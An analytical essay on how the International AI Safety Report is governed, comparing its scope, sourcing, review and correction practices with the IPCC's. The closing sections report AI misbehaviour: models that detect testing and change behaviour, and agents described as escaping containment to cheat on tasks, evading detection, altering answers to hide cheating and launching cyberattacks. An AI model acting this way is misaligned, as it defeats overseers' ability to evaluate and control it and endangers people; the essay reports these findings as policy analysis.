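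IPCC members also have more ways to take part. Their delegates sit in the plenary and their national focal points nominate authors, while a country on the AI panel can nominate one adviser and no writers. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), a paper proposing that a leading AI conference organise a similar effort, attributes the IPCC's inclusiveness to its broad call for nominations.

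A focal point also has the advantage of being an office, which normally remains when its holder leaves, whereas the AI panel depends on individuals. Australia and the Philippines had no nominee in July 2025, when work on the 2026 edition was well under way. Both had one by the time it was published, but the new nominees had missed part of the process.

The usual argument against wider membership, that it takes time, applies less strongly to a panel that only comments. Pouget and colleagues note that the IPCC's process is slow and demands considerable investment and expertise from participating states, but much of that time and investment goes into scoping, recruiting hundreds of authors and getting governments to agree on wording. If 60 countries sent nominees instead of 29, the secretariat would have more comments to sort and meetings would be harder to run, but no additional member could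 block a sentence. The UK could invite every UN member to nominate someone, set a firm deadline for comments, and probably still publish once a year.

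## What the report covers and leaves out

The chair decides the report's scope, with advice from the panel. Under the UK government's principles and procedures, the report should comprehensively cover whichever AI systems are in scope. On a plain reading, this means the chair picks a class of systems and the writers then try to cover all its risks. The Interim Report and the 2025 edition roughly followed this approach. For the 2026 edition, Bengio kept the same class of systems but dropped several of its risks from the report.

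### Five limits and the reasons for them

Every version of the report covers only general-purpose AI. The UK government's 2025 edition defines this to include models that developers can adapt to a wide variety of tasks. The tasks can all be in one field, so AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, counts as general-purpose. The report focuses on general-purpose systems that are at least as capable as the best ones at the time.

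The report covers only general-purpose AI. It excludes narrow AI, which performs one task or a few similar ones. Its writers acknowledge that narrow AI can do serious harm, such as biased hiring decisions, car crashes and bad medical recommendations. Pouget and colleagues add recommendation algorithms and facial recognition as examples of narrow AI, and describe general-purpose systems as only a small part of AI. The UK government's Interim Report gave two reasons for the limit: the writers had little time, and general-purpose AI was advancing fastest while researchers had studied its risks less. The 2025 edition, whose writers had more time, gave only the second reason.

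Both of those versions also exclude military uses, such as lethal autonomous weapons, on the grounds that other forums, which they don't name, cover them. The 2026 edition's statement of scope doesn't mention military use. The boundary between military and other uses is unclear in any case, because the same edition discusses biological weapons and cyberattacks by groups associated with states.

The 2025 edition calls the benefits of general-purpose AI "vast" but places them outside its scope, because people can enjoy them safely only if someone manages the risks. That is a good reason to study risks, but it doesn't explain why a report for policymakers should leave the benefits out. The report itself notes that "holistic policymaking" has to consider both.

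The Interim Report and the 2025 edition also leave out how regulation might affect how quickly companies develop AI and people adopt it. Both accept that it may have an effect, and explain the omission only by saying that their focus is mainly technical. The gap is awkward for ministers, because the forecasts of future capabilities depend partly on what ministers decide.

The ban on policy recommendations is the only one of the five limits that the principles and procedures impose. The 2025 edition justifies this on the grounds that policymakers have to choose how to balance opportunities against risks, and how cautious to be when a risk is unclear. The writers sometimes come close to advice. One heading in the 2026 summary reads "Layering multiple approaches offers more robust risk management", which is a claim about what works, but a regulator could easily take it as a suggestion. Ministers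 write more freely in their forewords. In the same edition, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, describes fair access to data and computing power as essential.

### What disappeared in 2026

The 2026 edition concentrates on "emerging risks", which Bengio and colleagues define as risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. In his foreword, Bengio attributes the change in scope to "extensive consultation", but he does not name the people he consulted or describe their advice. He argues that rigorous analysis is especially valuable at the frontier because uncertainty is high there, and that a narrower report complements other efforts such as the UN's scientific panel. The report also cites the Bletchley Declaration, which singled out risks at the frontier but recognised wider effects on human rights, fairness and privacy too. The report leaves those wider effects to others.

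The tables of contents show how much changed. The page counts below are based on each section's starting page and are only a rough guide to how deeply each section covers its topic.

| Section | Pages in 2025 edition | Pages in 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| *In both editions* | | |
| Fake or AI-generated content | 5 | 5 |
| Manipulation | 5 | 7 |
| Cyberattacks | 7 | 7 |
| Biological and chemical risks | 9 | 7 |
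| Reliability | 4 | 5 |
| Loss of control | 10 | 8 |
| Labour market | 9 | 5 |
| *Dropped in 2026* | | |
| Bias | 8 | – |
| Global research divide | 4 | – |
| Market concentration and single points of failure | 5 | – |
| Environment | 11 | – |
| Privacy | 5 | – |
| Copyright | 5 | – |
| *Added in 2026* | | |
| Human autonomy | – | 7 |
| Total | 87 | 51 |

The six dropped sections filled 38 of the 87 pages. The 2026 edition has a footnote about its narrower scope, which lists bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright as examples of omitted topics. The footnote doesn't mention market concentration or the research divide.

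Some of the material still appears elsewhere. The chapter on capabilities notes that models perform worse in languages that are less common in their training data, a problem related to bias. The opening pages describe how unevenly countries have adopted AI, which relates to the global divide, though the old section was about who can afford to develop AI, not who uses it. The section on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, has moved from the end of the 2025 chapter on risks to the chapter on risk management. That chapter also has a new section on making society more resilient to AI-related shocks. No section replaces the earlier one on technical methods for protecting privacy.

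The narrowing also reversed earlier plans. In a note to the UK government's Interim Report, Bengio wrote that the next report would cover the environment in more detail, and that he would like it to say more about the global "AI Divide". The environment section was the longest risk section in the 2025 edition, but the 2026 edition dropped the sections on both topics. Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee to the panel, had asked for future editions to assess effects on education and democratic processes, and to cover the role of human rights assessments before deployment. The 2026 edition moved away from that request as well.

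The definition of emerging risks does not fully explain which topics the report kept. The new section on human autonomy covers weaker critical thinking, people trusting AI output without enough scrutiny, and loneliness among some users of AI companion apps. These problems may be recent, but it isn't obvious that they depend on the most capable models. Environmental impact depends at least partly on those models, since they take the most computing power to train.

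### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues justify the attention to unsettled risks by describing an "evidence dilemma". General-purpose AI changes quickly, while evidence about its effects takes time to collect and assess. A government that acts early, on thin evidence, may adopt measures that prove useless or harmful and are then hard to remove, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to a harm that has already spread. The UK government's 2025 edition gives the example of students using AI to cheat, which went from negligible to widespread within a year.

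The 2025 edition presented the dilemma as a finding, one of several reasons why the risks are hard to manage. It also described two partial remedies. Some companies and governments were setting up early warning systems, in which new evidence of a risk triggers a specific response. Others required developers to provide evidence of safety before releasing a model.

In the 2026 edition, the dilemma became a criterion for choosing topics. Bengio and colleagues reason that it is most acute where scientific understanding is most limited, so the report should concentrate on those areas. This is persuasive for a risk like loss of control, where a mistake could be severe, experts disagree widely and few officials can judge the research for themselves. A literature review can show a minister how little is known about such a risk, though it arguably has least to offer where there is little literature.

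The actual list of topics fits the criterion less well. Bengio and colleagues describe the evidence of harm from AI-generated media as robust, and the report kept its section on that topic. It dropped its section on the environment, although the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) lists the environment among the subjects on which scientists cannot yet draw confident conclusions. Companies have no standard way to measure and report the energy and water AI uses, or the waste it produces, over its full life cycle.

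The other limits of scope also leave one side of the dilemma, the risk of acting too early, thinly covered. Acting too early can deprive a country of some of AI's benefits and slow development, and the 2025 edition excludes both subjects. It covers the danger of waiting in much more depth, and it identifies safeguards that work poorly.

### Whether the scope decides the message

A report that covers only risks will leave most readers with the impression that AI is risky, whatever it finds about any particular risk. Limiting it further to frontier risks suggests that governments should worry about those first. The chair sets both limits before the writers weigh any evidence.

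Pouget and colleagues raised this problem in 2024, when the scope was still fairly broad. They warned that a narrow scope could amount to implicitly ranking advanced AI risks above other concerns. It could also frustrate countries that worry more about missing out on the technology, among which they included many low-income countries, China and France. Vaishnaw's foreword to the 2026 edition, which dropped the section on the research divide, supports their point. He writes that for India and the Global South, AI safety is closely tied to inclusion and institutional readiness.

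A week after the 2025 edition came out, Dobbe (2025) objected in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* that the writers listed risks without discussing how complete the list was or how they had decided what to include. Dobbe, who researches system safety at Delft University of Technology, also found the report's focus on technical fixes too narrow, because system safety engineers look for hazards in organisations and human behaviour as well as in machines. The 2026 edition lists Dobbe among its informal reviewers, and its chapter on risk management is no longer limited to technical approaches. The report still does not fully address the complaint about how risks are selected, and that complaint matters more now that the list is shorter.

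Critics have made similar complaints about the UN panel. Tech Policy Press' *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* argues that definitions shape policy, and that a shared evidence base could become the only frame of reference for countries without AI research capacity. The International AI Safety Report could become the same for those countries. A country with many AI researchers can commission its own review of the topics that Bengio left out, but Rwanda, for example, would find that harder.

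Every edition states its main limits in its opening pages. Covering only risks also doesn't require the report to find each risk large. The 2026 edition reports that early evidence shows no effect on overall employment, and that the systems it examined lacked the capabilities to escape human control. The scope therefore affects the general impression more than the individual findings. A casual reader learns less about the scope from the title. The Interim Report was about "the Safety of Advanced AI", but the series is now called the International AI Safety Report, a broader name even though the scope has narrowed.

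The other main defence is that different bodies can cover the rest. Despite their criticisms, Pouget and colleagues recommended that the UN process they favoured cover benefits as well as risks, while the yearly report kept to advanced AI. They argued that a wider scope would slow the yearly report down and give governments more to disagree about. It could also worry countries such as Britain and the United States, which might think it diluted the discussion of risk.

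The UN panel's first publication, a preliminary report, partly supports this defence. It covers benefits in science, health, education and agriculture, and has sections on the environment, human rights and democracy. It also discusses AI's unequal performance across languages. In one example, machine translation involving Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, turned "smallpox" into "syphilis".

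But the two reports do not fully complement each other. The preliminary report came out five months after the 2026 edition, and until then readers had only the promise of a complement. It is not meant to cover every opportunity and risk, and a separate brief on the environment is still planned. Its main topic, like the 2026 edition's, is general-purpose AI, so narrow AI gets much less attention.

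Neither report covers military AI. The General Assembly resolution that created the UN panel restricts it to non-military matters. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), another assessment of advanced AI, also leaves out military applications, though it calls them an important part of the subject. The argument that somebody else is covering the topic therefore looks weak for military AI.

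### How the IPCC chooses its subjects

Governments settle the outline of an IPCC report before the bureau selects its authors, so the writers don't have the final say on its subjects. According to Pouget and colleagues, the UN-linked biodiversity body IPBES works similarly, and its member states take part in the initial discussions of objectives, scope and outline.

A government that has agreed to a chapter will find it harder to dismiss the subject as irrelevant later, and governments can ask for the topics they need. But seeking governments' agreement causes delay and risks letting them keep uncomfortable subjects out. The UN panel's authors, for example, cannot lift its ban on military topics themselves. Bengio could restore a section on the environment to the next edition of the International AI Safety Report without asking any government.

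The IPCC aims to be relevant to policy without prescribing it, and the AI report's 2025 edition states a similar aim. But the IPCC interprets this aim less restrictively. One of its three working groups covers mitigation, meaning ways to limit climate change, and assesses what different policies cost and achieve without telling governments which to adopt. By that standard, the AI report could examine how regulation affects the pace of AI development and remain neutral.

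The report could also adopt some of the IPCC's openness about scope without giving governments a veto. The chair could publish a draft outline, invite comments for a few weeks, and then explain why each topic was included or left out. The planning phase of the 2026 edition would have been long enough for this.

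## How sources are chosen and drafts are reviewed

Once the chair has settled the topics, the writers decide which research to rely on. The UK government's principles and procedures let them use work that has not been through peer review (checks by other specialists before a journal or conference accepts a paper), as long as they cite "only high-quality sources". This is because peer review often takes months, and by the time a journal publishes a study of an AI model, the model may have a successor.

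### Six signs of a good source

The procedures don't define high quality. The introductions to the Interim Report and the UK government's 2025 edition come closer, with the same list of six signs. A good source:

- makes an original contribution that advances the field
- engages comprehensively with existing research, cites it where appropriate and interprets it accurately
- discusses possible objections to its claims in good faith
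- describes its methods clearly and discusses the choice of methods critically
- points out the limitations of those methods
- has influenced other scientists.

These questions are sensible, but two careful readers could easily answer them differently. The list has no weights and no minimum score, and other signs may count too. The 2025 edition calls the six items "indicators", which is looser and fits them better than "criteria", the word used in the Interim Report.

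The 2026 edition cites the system card for GPT-5, OpenAI's own account of how it tested that model. A reader using the list correctly could accept the card because it contains original results and many researchers have used it, or reject it because a company has little reason to press the strongest objections to its own product.

Influence is especially hard to judge for new work. The 2026 edition cites a technical paper on the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 that came out in December 2025, about two months before the edition, which was too soon to know how much it would influence other scientists. The edition also cites surveys, which are hard to judge on originality because they mostly summarise other people's work. Readers would probably agree most often about methods and limitations, since they can check whether a paper discusses them.

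The list still helps writers defend a source and reviewers challenge one, but outsiders can't see how anyone applied it to a particular paper. The introduction to the 2026 edition omits the list and mentions only a broad range of scientific, technical and socioeconomic evidence. It does say that the evidence is uneven, and that the evidence for some risks consists largely of modelling, laboratory studies and theory.

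### What the asterisk marks

An asterisk after a reference number marks work from the AI industry. It appears in the text as well as in the reference list, so readers see it next to the claim that the source supports.

The rule for marking sources with an asterisk has changed. In the UK government's Interim Report, a source had an asterisk if an AI company published it, or if it was a preprint (a paper posted online before peer review) and at least half of its authors worked at an AI company. The 2025 edition limited the rule to for-profit AI companies and warned that the marking might be incomplete. The 2026 edition requires more than half of a paper's authors to work at such companies, and it applies this test to papers in general instead of only to preprints.

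The last change matters because company researchers also publish in journals and at conferences. Most of that work needed no asterisk under the 2025 wording but needs one under the 2026 wording, and the writers don't seem to have gone back and added the marks. Researchers at Google wrote most or all of the papers that introduced the transformer, the design behind most current models, and chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning. A well-known paper on training models with human feedback came mainly from OpenAI. None of the three has an asterisk in the 2026 edition. Other papers have an asterisk by mistake, such as the one on Octo, a robot-control model built mostly by university researchers.

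Of the first 100 references in the 2026 edition, 45 have an asterisk. This exaggerates the industry's share, because the first 39 come from a table of AI products, and a product's maker is the obvious source for information about it. Among the other 61 references, 14 have an asterisk, or 23%. Adding the three missing asterisks mentioned above would raise that to 28%. Most of these 61 references support a basic explanation of how AI works, so the share could be quite different in other sections, such as the one on the labour market.

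An asterisk marks a source whose authors may have an interest in its conclusions. It doesn't show whether the work has passed peer review, and it doesn't cover academics who receive company funding.

The writers needed some company evidence because developers know how they trained their models, see how people use them and can test them before anyone else. Bengio and colleagues report that criminals and groups associated with states use AI in cyberattacks, and much of their evidence comes from security analyses by AI companies, which can observe activity on their own systems. They also report that several developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Without the companies' own accounts, outsiders would know little about those decisions.

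This leaves the report dependent on what companies choose to publish. The 2025 edition acknowledges that companies often share only limited information, especially before a model's wide release, and that they give commercial and safety reasons. The asterisk can flag only tests that a company publishes, so readers would not know if the company had published a reassuring test and withheld a worrying one.

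### Who reads the drafts

Outside specialists see the sections first, while writers can still restructure them fairly easily. These specialists probably include many of the informal reviewers thanked in the 2026 edition. The edition lists those reviewers without their employers, although some of them, including James Manyika of Google and Allan Dafoe of Google DeepMind, work at AI companies.

The combined draft then goes to the panel, the senior advisers, companies and civil society organisations for review. The edition's recommended citation lists the panel members and senior advisers as authors alongside the people who wrote the text, so they are not quite outside reviewers. A journal would not normally let a paper's authors referee it. Shared credit gives them a reason to read carefully, since their own reputations are at stake, but it may also make them less detached.

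The number of civil society reviewers rose from 19 in 2025 to 30 in 2026. The new reviewers include the African Centre for Technology Studies, AI Safety Asia and the Institute for Law & AI. The category is broad enough to include NASSCOM, the trade association of India's technology industry.

Five of the 30 reviewing organisations also employed someone on the writing team: the Alan Turing Institute, the Carnegie Endowment, the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and SaferAI. SaferAI's Malcolm Murray led one of the three chapters. The review was therefore a little less independent than the list of organisations makes it look, though such overlap is hard to avoid in a small field and a colleague can be a severe critic.

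The team incorporates comments "where appropriate", and nobody outside it has the job of checking whether it dealt with a serious objection. A panel member who still disagrees can have a differing view printed, but companies, civil society groups and outside specialists cannot.

The written principles and procedures provide for comments from the panel and guidance from the senior advisers, but they don't mention outside specialists, companies or civil society groups. These reviewers take part because Bengio and the secretariat chose to ask them, and a future chair could stop asking without breaking any rule.

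### From excluding companies to inviting them

Bengio explained in a note at the end of the Interim Report that he had accepted input only from the writers, the senior advisers and specialists on particular sections, including a few civil society groups. He had "intentionally excluded" the private sector at that stage to avoid conflicts of interest.

The policy mostly kept company staff away from the draft, but the panel included three company executives. The writers also relied on company documents, and the first few entries in the reference list include technical reports on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

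In the same note, Bengio announced that he would change the policy. He reasoned that companies had driven most of the recent advances in AI and had produced research on risk that the report already cited. He invited companies and civil society groups to submit evidence for the next version by email. The UK government's press release *Safety of advanced AI under the spotlight* (2024) also promised that a range of contributors would inform the final report. By the time the 2025 edition came out, companies were reviewing the draft as well as submitting evidence.

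| Edition reviewed | Companies |
|---|---|
| 2025 and 2026 | Advai, Anthropic, Cohere, Deloitte, G42, Google DeepMind, Harmony Intelligence, Hugging Face, IBM, Meta, Microsoft |
| 2025 only | Lelapa AI, Shutterstock, Zhipu.ai |
| 2026 only | Digital Umuganda, Domyn, HumAIn, LG AI Research, Naver, OpenAI, Qhala |

Fourteen companies reviewed the 2025 edition and 18 reviewed the 2026 edition. OpenAI did not review the 2025 edition, although Bengio opened it with a note about test results for one of the company's unreleased models. Zhipu was the only leading Chinese developer to take part in 2025, and none did in 2026. The 2026 edition discusses models from several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, but none of them reviewed it for mistakes about their products. The reviewer lists don't show whether these companies declined or were not invited.

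These lists are hard to reconcile with the UK government's claim of "no industry or government influence over the content" of the 2025 edition. Bengio writes in its foreword that industry and civil society reviewers made the report more comprehensive, which means they influenced its content.

Companies did not control the text, however, and the 2025 edition contains passages that company reviewers had reason to dislike. It warns that competitive pressure may lead developers to put less time and money into managing risks. The 2026 edition adds that developers have incentives to keep important information to themselves. These passages show that companies could not remove everything unwelcome, but a reader would have to compare the drafts with the comments on them to learn whether the writers softened anything else.

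Inviting companies to review drafts was probably still the right decision. Anthropic's staff can spot a mistake about an Anthropic model that no outsider would notice. They could also argue that the draft exaggerates a risk, citing internal results that nobody else can check. The writers need to hear such corrections but be wary of such arguments, and readers would find it easier to trust the writers if they could see both kinds of comment.

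### How the IPCC reviews a draft

The IPCC's *Preparing Reports* describes a longer process. Experts comment on a first draft of the chapters. The authors consider every comment as they write a second draft, and they also write a first draft of the summary for policymakers. Experts and governments then comment on the second draft and the summary at the same time. After another revision, governments send written comments on the final draft of the summary before they meet to approve it.

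Experts can volunteer to review IPCC drafts, whereas the AI report's team seems to choose whom to ask. An IPCC fact sheet for reviewers (2024) describes the review as "essentially open to all" because people declare their own expertise. The InterAcademy Partnership, a global network of science academies, says the IPCC accepts everyone who registers unless they show no relevant qualification. It expected reviews of the current cycle's reports to run from October 2025 until 2027.

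An oil company's scientist, a campaigner, or a researcher the authors have never met can sign up to review an IPCC draft. Reviewers agree not to quote or circulate the draft, and they send their comments through a web portal. They often point out published papers the authors missed. The IPCC prints reviewers' names but warns that having been a reviewer does not prove expertise.

Each chapter also has *review editors*, usually two to four, whom the bureau selects. According to the IPCC's role descriptions (2024), they attend the meetings at which the authors go through the comments, make sure that each comment gets proper consideration, advise on contentious issues, and ensure that the chapter reflects genuine controversies. They don't draft the text, and the authors still decide what to write. The AI report's senior advisers come closest to this role, but they also guide the writers from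 the start.

The scale is very different too. For the physical science volume of the latest complete assessment, published in 2021, the IPCC counted 234 authors and 14,000 publications. The draft chapters and summary drew these comments:

| Stage | Comments |
|---|---|
| First draft | 23,462 |
| Second draft, with the first version of the summary | 51,387 |
| Final government comments on the summary | 3,158 |
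| Total | 78,007 |

The review comments came from 1,891 individual experts and 47 governments. The authors published their replies to comments on the first two drafts, an average of about 320 replies per author.

Open review has its own weaknesses. About three-quarters of the IPCC's member governments sent no comments on that volume. An author with hundreds of replies to write will keep many short, and an important objection can get lost among thousands of small corrections. But a determined reader can look up what critics said about a paragraph and how the authors answered.

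### The Himalayan glacier error

This system still let a serious error into the IPCC's Fourth Assessment Report, published in 2007. The chapter on Asia stated that the Himalayan glaciers had a very high likelihood of disappearing by 2035 if the Earth kept warming at its current rate. Many of these glaciers are far too thick to melt that quickly, and no peer-reviewed study supported the 2035 date. The chapter cited a report by the conservation charity WWF, which had taken the date from a 1999 article in the magazine *New Scientist*.

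Some reviewers had questioned the passage, but the authors did not address their questions adequately, and the review editors did not make them do so. The IPCC acknowledged the mistake in January 2010, almost three years after the chapter came out. The claim took up a few lines and did not appear in the summary for policymakers, but critics used it to attack the whole assessment.

The IPCC then asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to examine its procedures. The council published its review at the end of August 2010, and the IPCC made improvements as a result, according to Hicks and Ward's briefing on how the IPCC writes its reports. The council judged that the assessment process had worked well overall, but it called for review editors to use their authority more fully, for clearer rules on sources outside peer review, and for a policy on conflicts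 of interest, among other changes.

The changes took more than a year. Governments dealt with the transparency, quality and efficiency of review at a meeting in Kampala in November 2011, and adopted revised procedures there (IPCC, 2011). They also considered anonymous expert review, but the IPCC still names its reviewers.

The IPCC's rules on sources are now stricter than the AI report's. IPCC authors may use reports from governments, companies and research institutes, but must take particular care to check their quality. They generally can't treat newspapers and magazines as valid scientific sources, and they can't use blogs at all. The 2026 edition of the AI report cites an Ada Lovelace Institute blog post on monitoring AI systems, which the IPCC's rules would not allow. Banning blogs would probably be a mistake for the AI report, since companies and research groups often announce important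 results in blog posts.

The glacier error is still a useful warning for the AI report. It began as a speculative remark and seemed more credible each time another publication repeated it. The same could easily happen in AI, where a claim from a company's blog post can appear in a think tank's report within weeks, and then in an assessment. The best protection is to trace each important claim back to the original evidence. The 2026 edition thanks one person for help with "quality control and formatting of citations", but it doesn't say whether this included checking claims against their sources.

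### Publishing comments

The AI report's team does not appear to have published the review comments on any edition, or its replies to them. The principles and procedures don't require it to, although their first principle is that the process should be "open and publicly known". Readers can see only the objections that panel members ask to have printed as differing views.

Replying to everyone would take time, and a yearly schedule leaves little of it. As a rough illustration, suppose that the 2026 edition's 48 companies and civil society groups, 32 panel members, 24 senior advisers and 70 informal reviewers had each sent 20 comments. The 33 writers would have received about 3,500 comments, or a little over 100 each. That is about a third of what each IPCC author faced, although they had several years. The team could reduce the work by answering only comments on the consolidated draft, or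 by grouping similar ones.

A more serious concern is that reviewers might be less candid if their comments were published. An official might hesitate to criticise a passage if a minister could later read the comment, and a company might stop sharing confidential facts. The IPCC reduces this problem by publishing comments only after a report is complete, and it still receives tens of thousands of them. The AI report's team could do the same, and could also remove confidential details or identify some reviewers only as "government" or "company". Even a short list of the main objections and replies would let readers judge how much influence companies had.

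### Correcting mistakes

The IPCC also has a protocol for handling errors, which it set up after the glacier affair. The protocol is a decision tree, with different steps for an alleged error in a chapter than for one in a summary for policymakers or a synthesis report. This makes sense because authors can't simply rewrite a summary that governments have approved. The protocol is now an annex to the procedures of the IPCC (2018), next to an annex on the use of literature.

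The AI report's principles and procedures contain nothing similar. The 2025 edition named the scientific lead, Sören Mindermann, as the contact for questions about its content. The 2026 edition gives only a general address for the secretariat. The change log on the UK government's web page for the 2025 edition lists the original publication and the addition of translated summaries, but no corrections. No edition appears to have a public list of errors.

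The 2026 edition contains some small errors. Its introduction describes a writing team of "over 100 independent experts", while an earlier page gives the team's size as just over 30. The recommended citation includes Edward Felten, a senior adviser to the 2025 edition, but the list of contributors does not. These errors are harmless, but a report with more than 150 pages of text on a fast-moving subject is likely to contain a few more serious ones.

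A yearly report needs a formal protocol for correcting errors less than the IPCC does, because its writers can fix a mistake in the next edition, while the IPCC's readers may wait six or seven years for a new assessment. But an official who used a wrong figure in March should not have to wait until the following February and compare two editions to discover the mistake. A web page with an address for reporting errors and a dated list of corrections would be enough. The AI report has an advantage over the IPCC here, because no government approves its wording and Bengio could correct a sentence on the day he learned it was wrong.

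## Cut-off dates and updates between editions

An annual report on AI is partly out of date on the day it appears, because its writers have to stop adding evidence before then. Every late addition needs checking and may contradict a passage that reviewers have already read. The writing period for the UK government's 2025 edition ended on 5 December 2024, 55 days before publication. The 2026 edition, by Bengio and colleagues, draws on evidence published before December 2025, with at least one exception, the December paper on DeepSeek-V3.2. It came out about nine weeks after the cut-off.

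Two months is quick for a document of this size, but the chair can do little to change the timing because each full edition has to be ready for a summit. If a company announces an important model in the last few weeks, he must leave it out, miss the summit or find another way to tell readers. Bengio faced this choice with the first full edition.

### The chair's note on o3

In December 2024, after the writers had finished, OpenAI announced early test results for a model called o3. Bengio covered them in a two-page "Chair's note", written in the first person and placed before the key findings.

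He wrote that o3 had done significantly better than any previous model on several of the field's hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and scientific reasoning. On some of them it beat many, but not all, human experts. Its result on one abstract reasoning test was a breakthrough that he and many other experts had thought out of reach until recently.

Bengio treated these results as evidence that AI progress might stay fast or even accelerate. They suggested that developers could overcome some earlier limitations through *inference scaling*, giving a model more computing power while it works on a problem. This makes models more expensive to use, but he cited R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, as a sign that researchers were lowering the cost. The reference to R1 also shows that he was still working on the note in the month it was published.

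Bengio was more careful about what the results meant for risk. OpenAI had not released o3, so the public knew nothing about how well it handled practical, open-ended work. He listed risks that the trend might affect, including cyberattacks, biological attacks, job losses and loss of control, but wrote that there was no evidence yet of real-world impacts and no information to confirm or rule out major new risks. He did not revise any of the edition's risk assessments, but asked readers to bear in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the experts wrote them. That was honest, but it left officials to guess how far to adjust, for example, the section on cyberattacks.

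Bengio doesn't say in the note why it is separate from the chapters, but the likely reason is that the other contributors' report was finished before the o3 results came out. If he had added o3 to the chapters, 95 other experts would have been named on judgements that many of them had never seen. A separate note made it clear that the views were his own. It also kept test results from a company with an unreleased product out of the main assessment. The drawback is that, as far as the edition shows, nobody else reviewed one of the first passages a reader sees.

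### The two Key Updates

The note covered one announcement. By autumn 2025 there had been many more, and Bengio's team began publishing Key Updates. Bengio described the first as a "bridge" to the next full edition, according to PR Newswire's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025). The table compares both updates with the 2026 edition by Bengio and colleagues.

| | First Key Update | Second Key Update | 2026 edition |
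|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 15 October 2025 | 25 November 2025 | 3 February 2026 |
| Pages | 32 | 28 | 220 |
| References | 168 | 175 | 1,451 |
| Writers, excluding the chair | 18 | 13 | 33 |
| Senior advisers | 23 | 23 | 24 |
| Individuals thanked for comments | 5 | 3 | about 70 |
| Companies and civil society groups listed as reviewers | 0 | 0 | 48 |

The UK government's first Key Update covers capabilities and their implications for risk, and answers some of the questions that Bengio's note left open. Models that reason step by step, such as o3, had made large gains on tests. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, rose from 41% to over 60% in less than a year. Progress on practical work was weaker, and the best agents completed fewer than 40% of the tasks in a realistic simulation of customer service.

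The update changed the risk assessment less than the capabilities assessment. Its writers reported that some models could tell when researchers were testing them and change their behaviour, which makes the tests less informative, but they stressed that most of this evidence came from laboratories. They still found little effect on overall employment. They also added a short section on AI companions, which had no section of their own in the 2025 edition.

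The UK government's second Key Update covered safeguards and risk management. It added the institutional practices of companies and governments to the technical approaches covered in the corresponding chapter of the 2025 edition. At least 12 companies had published or announced frameworks for managing the risks of their most capable models, more than twice as many as at the start of the year. Safeguards against one common type of attack had improved, but an attacker with ten attempts still succeeded about half the time. The update concluded that the overall effectiveness of these measures remained uncertain. It left the topic of societal resilience for the 2026 edition.

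The first update came eight and a half months after the 2025 edition, and the second update and the 2026 edition followed within the next 16 weeks. This uneven timing may be because planning for the 2026 edition lasted until July 2025, and the updates relied on many of the same writers.

The evidence in the updates was not much newer at publication than that in a full edition. Neither update states a cut-off date, but the first gives some test scores as of August, between six and ten weeks before it came out. The second cites papers from October, so its newest evidence was less than eight weeks old at publication. The updates helped mainly by giving the team two more publication dates in the year.

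### How thoroughly experts reviewed the updates

When the first update came out, Bengio and colleagues wrote that it maintained the report's "high standards, expert input, and backing of 30 countries". Readers have few ways to check the claims about standards and expert input, because the updates do not describe any review process, whereas the 2026 edition sets out the stages of its review.

The acknowledgements suggest that outside review was lighter for the updates than for the 2026 edition. The first update thanks five people for support, comments and feedback, and the second thanks three. All eight also appear among the informal reviewers of the 2026 edition. The difference remains after allowing for length. The first update had about one named commenter for every six pages, the second had one for every nine, and the 2026 edition had one for every three, not counting the 48 organisations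 that also reviewed it.

Neither update lists any companies or civil society groups as reviewers. However, the Australian government's web page on the second update names four Australian organisations as contributors, including the Gradient Institute and Harmony Intelligence. All four reviewed the 2026 edition, and the government revised the page after that edition came out, so the names may have come from the 2026 list of reviewers.

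It is harder to tell how closely the panel and the senior advisers read the updates. The statement that the panel gave only technical feedback implies that members saw a draft of each update. But the 2026 edition carries the same statement, so it does not show how long members had to review each update or how many drafts they saw. The updates list 23 senior advisers but do not describe what they did.

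The lack of company reviewers matters most for the second update, because it assesses the companies' own safety measures. Keeping companies away from the draft protected it from lobbying, but it also excluded the people best placed to spot mistakes about their frameworks. Some small errors got through. The reference number given for China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 leads to a Californian law, which a reviewer who knew Chinese policy might well have caught, and two different sources share the number 151. Full editions contain small errors too, so these don't prove that the review was careless.

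### How quickly the 2026 edition aged

Findings in the 2026 edition can age very differently. In one, Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, could now "reliably" handle some coding tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes the year before.

That half-hour figure would soon be out of date, because it had at least tripled in a year. If growth continued at the same rate, it would be too low by a factor of three by the end of 2026, and by more if growth sped up. In a speech to the UN Security Council in September 2026, Bengio described agents that had autonomously launched coordinated cyberattacks. He gave no task lengths, but such an operation seems unlikely to have been a series of half-hour programming jobs.

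The figure was also confusing when it was new. Four months earlier, the first Key Update had reported that the best agents could complete tasks over two hours long. The update counted tasks that agents completed half the time, while the edition's word "reliably" implies a stricter standard, which the summary does not define. A reader who missed this difference could conclude that agents had got worse.

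The second statement is about loss of control, which the edition defines as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. The edition's summary states that current systems "lack the capabilities to pose such risks" but are improving in relevant areas. In his September speech to the Security Council, Bengio said that AI agents had recently escaped their containment to cheat on assigned tasks, tried to evade detection and altered their answers to hide the cheating. The UN panel published its brief on the Hugging Face break-in the same week.

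These incidents don't strictly refute the statement. An agent that breaks out and is then stopped has not put itself permanently beyond control, and the edition had warned that models were getting better at finding loopholes in tests. But an official who reads the summary in December 2026 will get a far more reassuring picture than the chair would now give. The word "current" makes this worse, because readers can easily take it to mean today's systems instead of those from 2025.

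No Key Update appears to have followed the 2026 edition in the ten months since it came out, a longer wait than for the first update in 2025.

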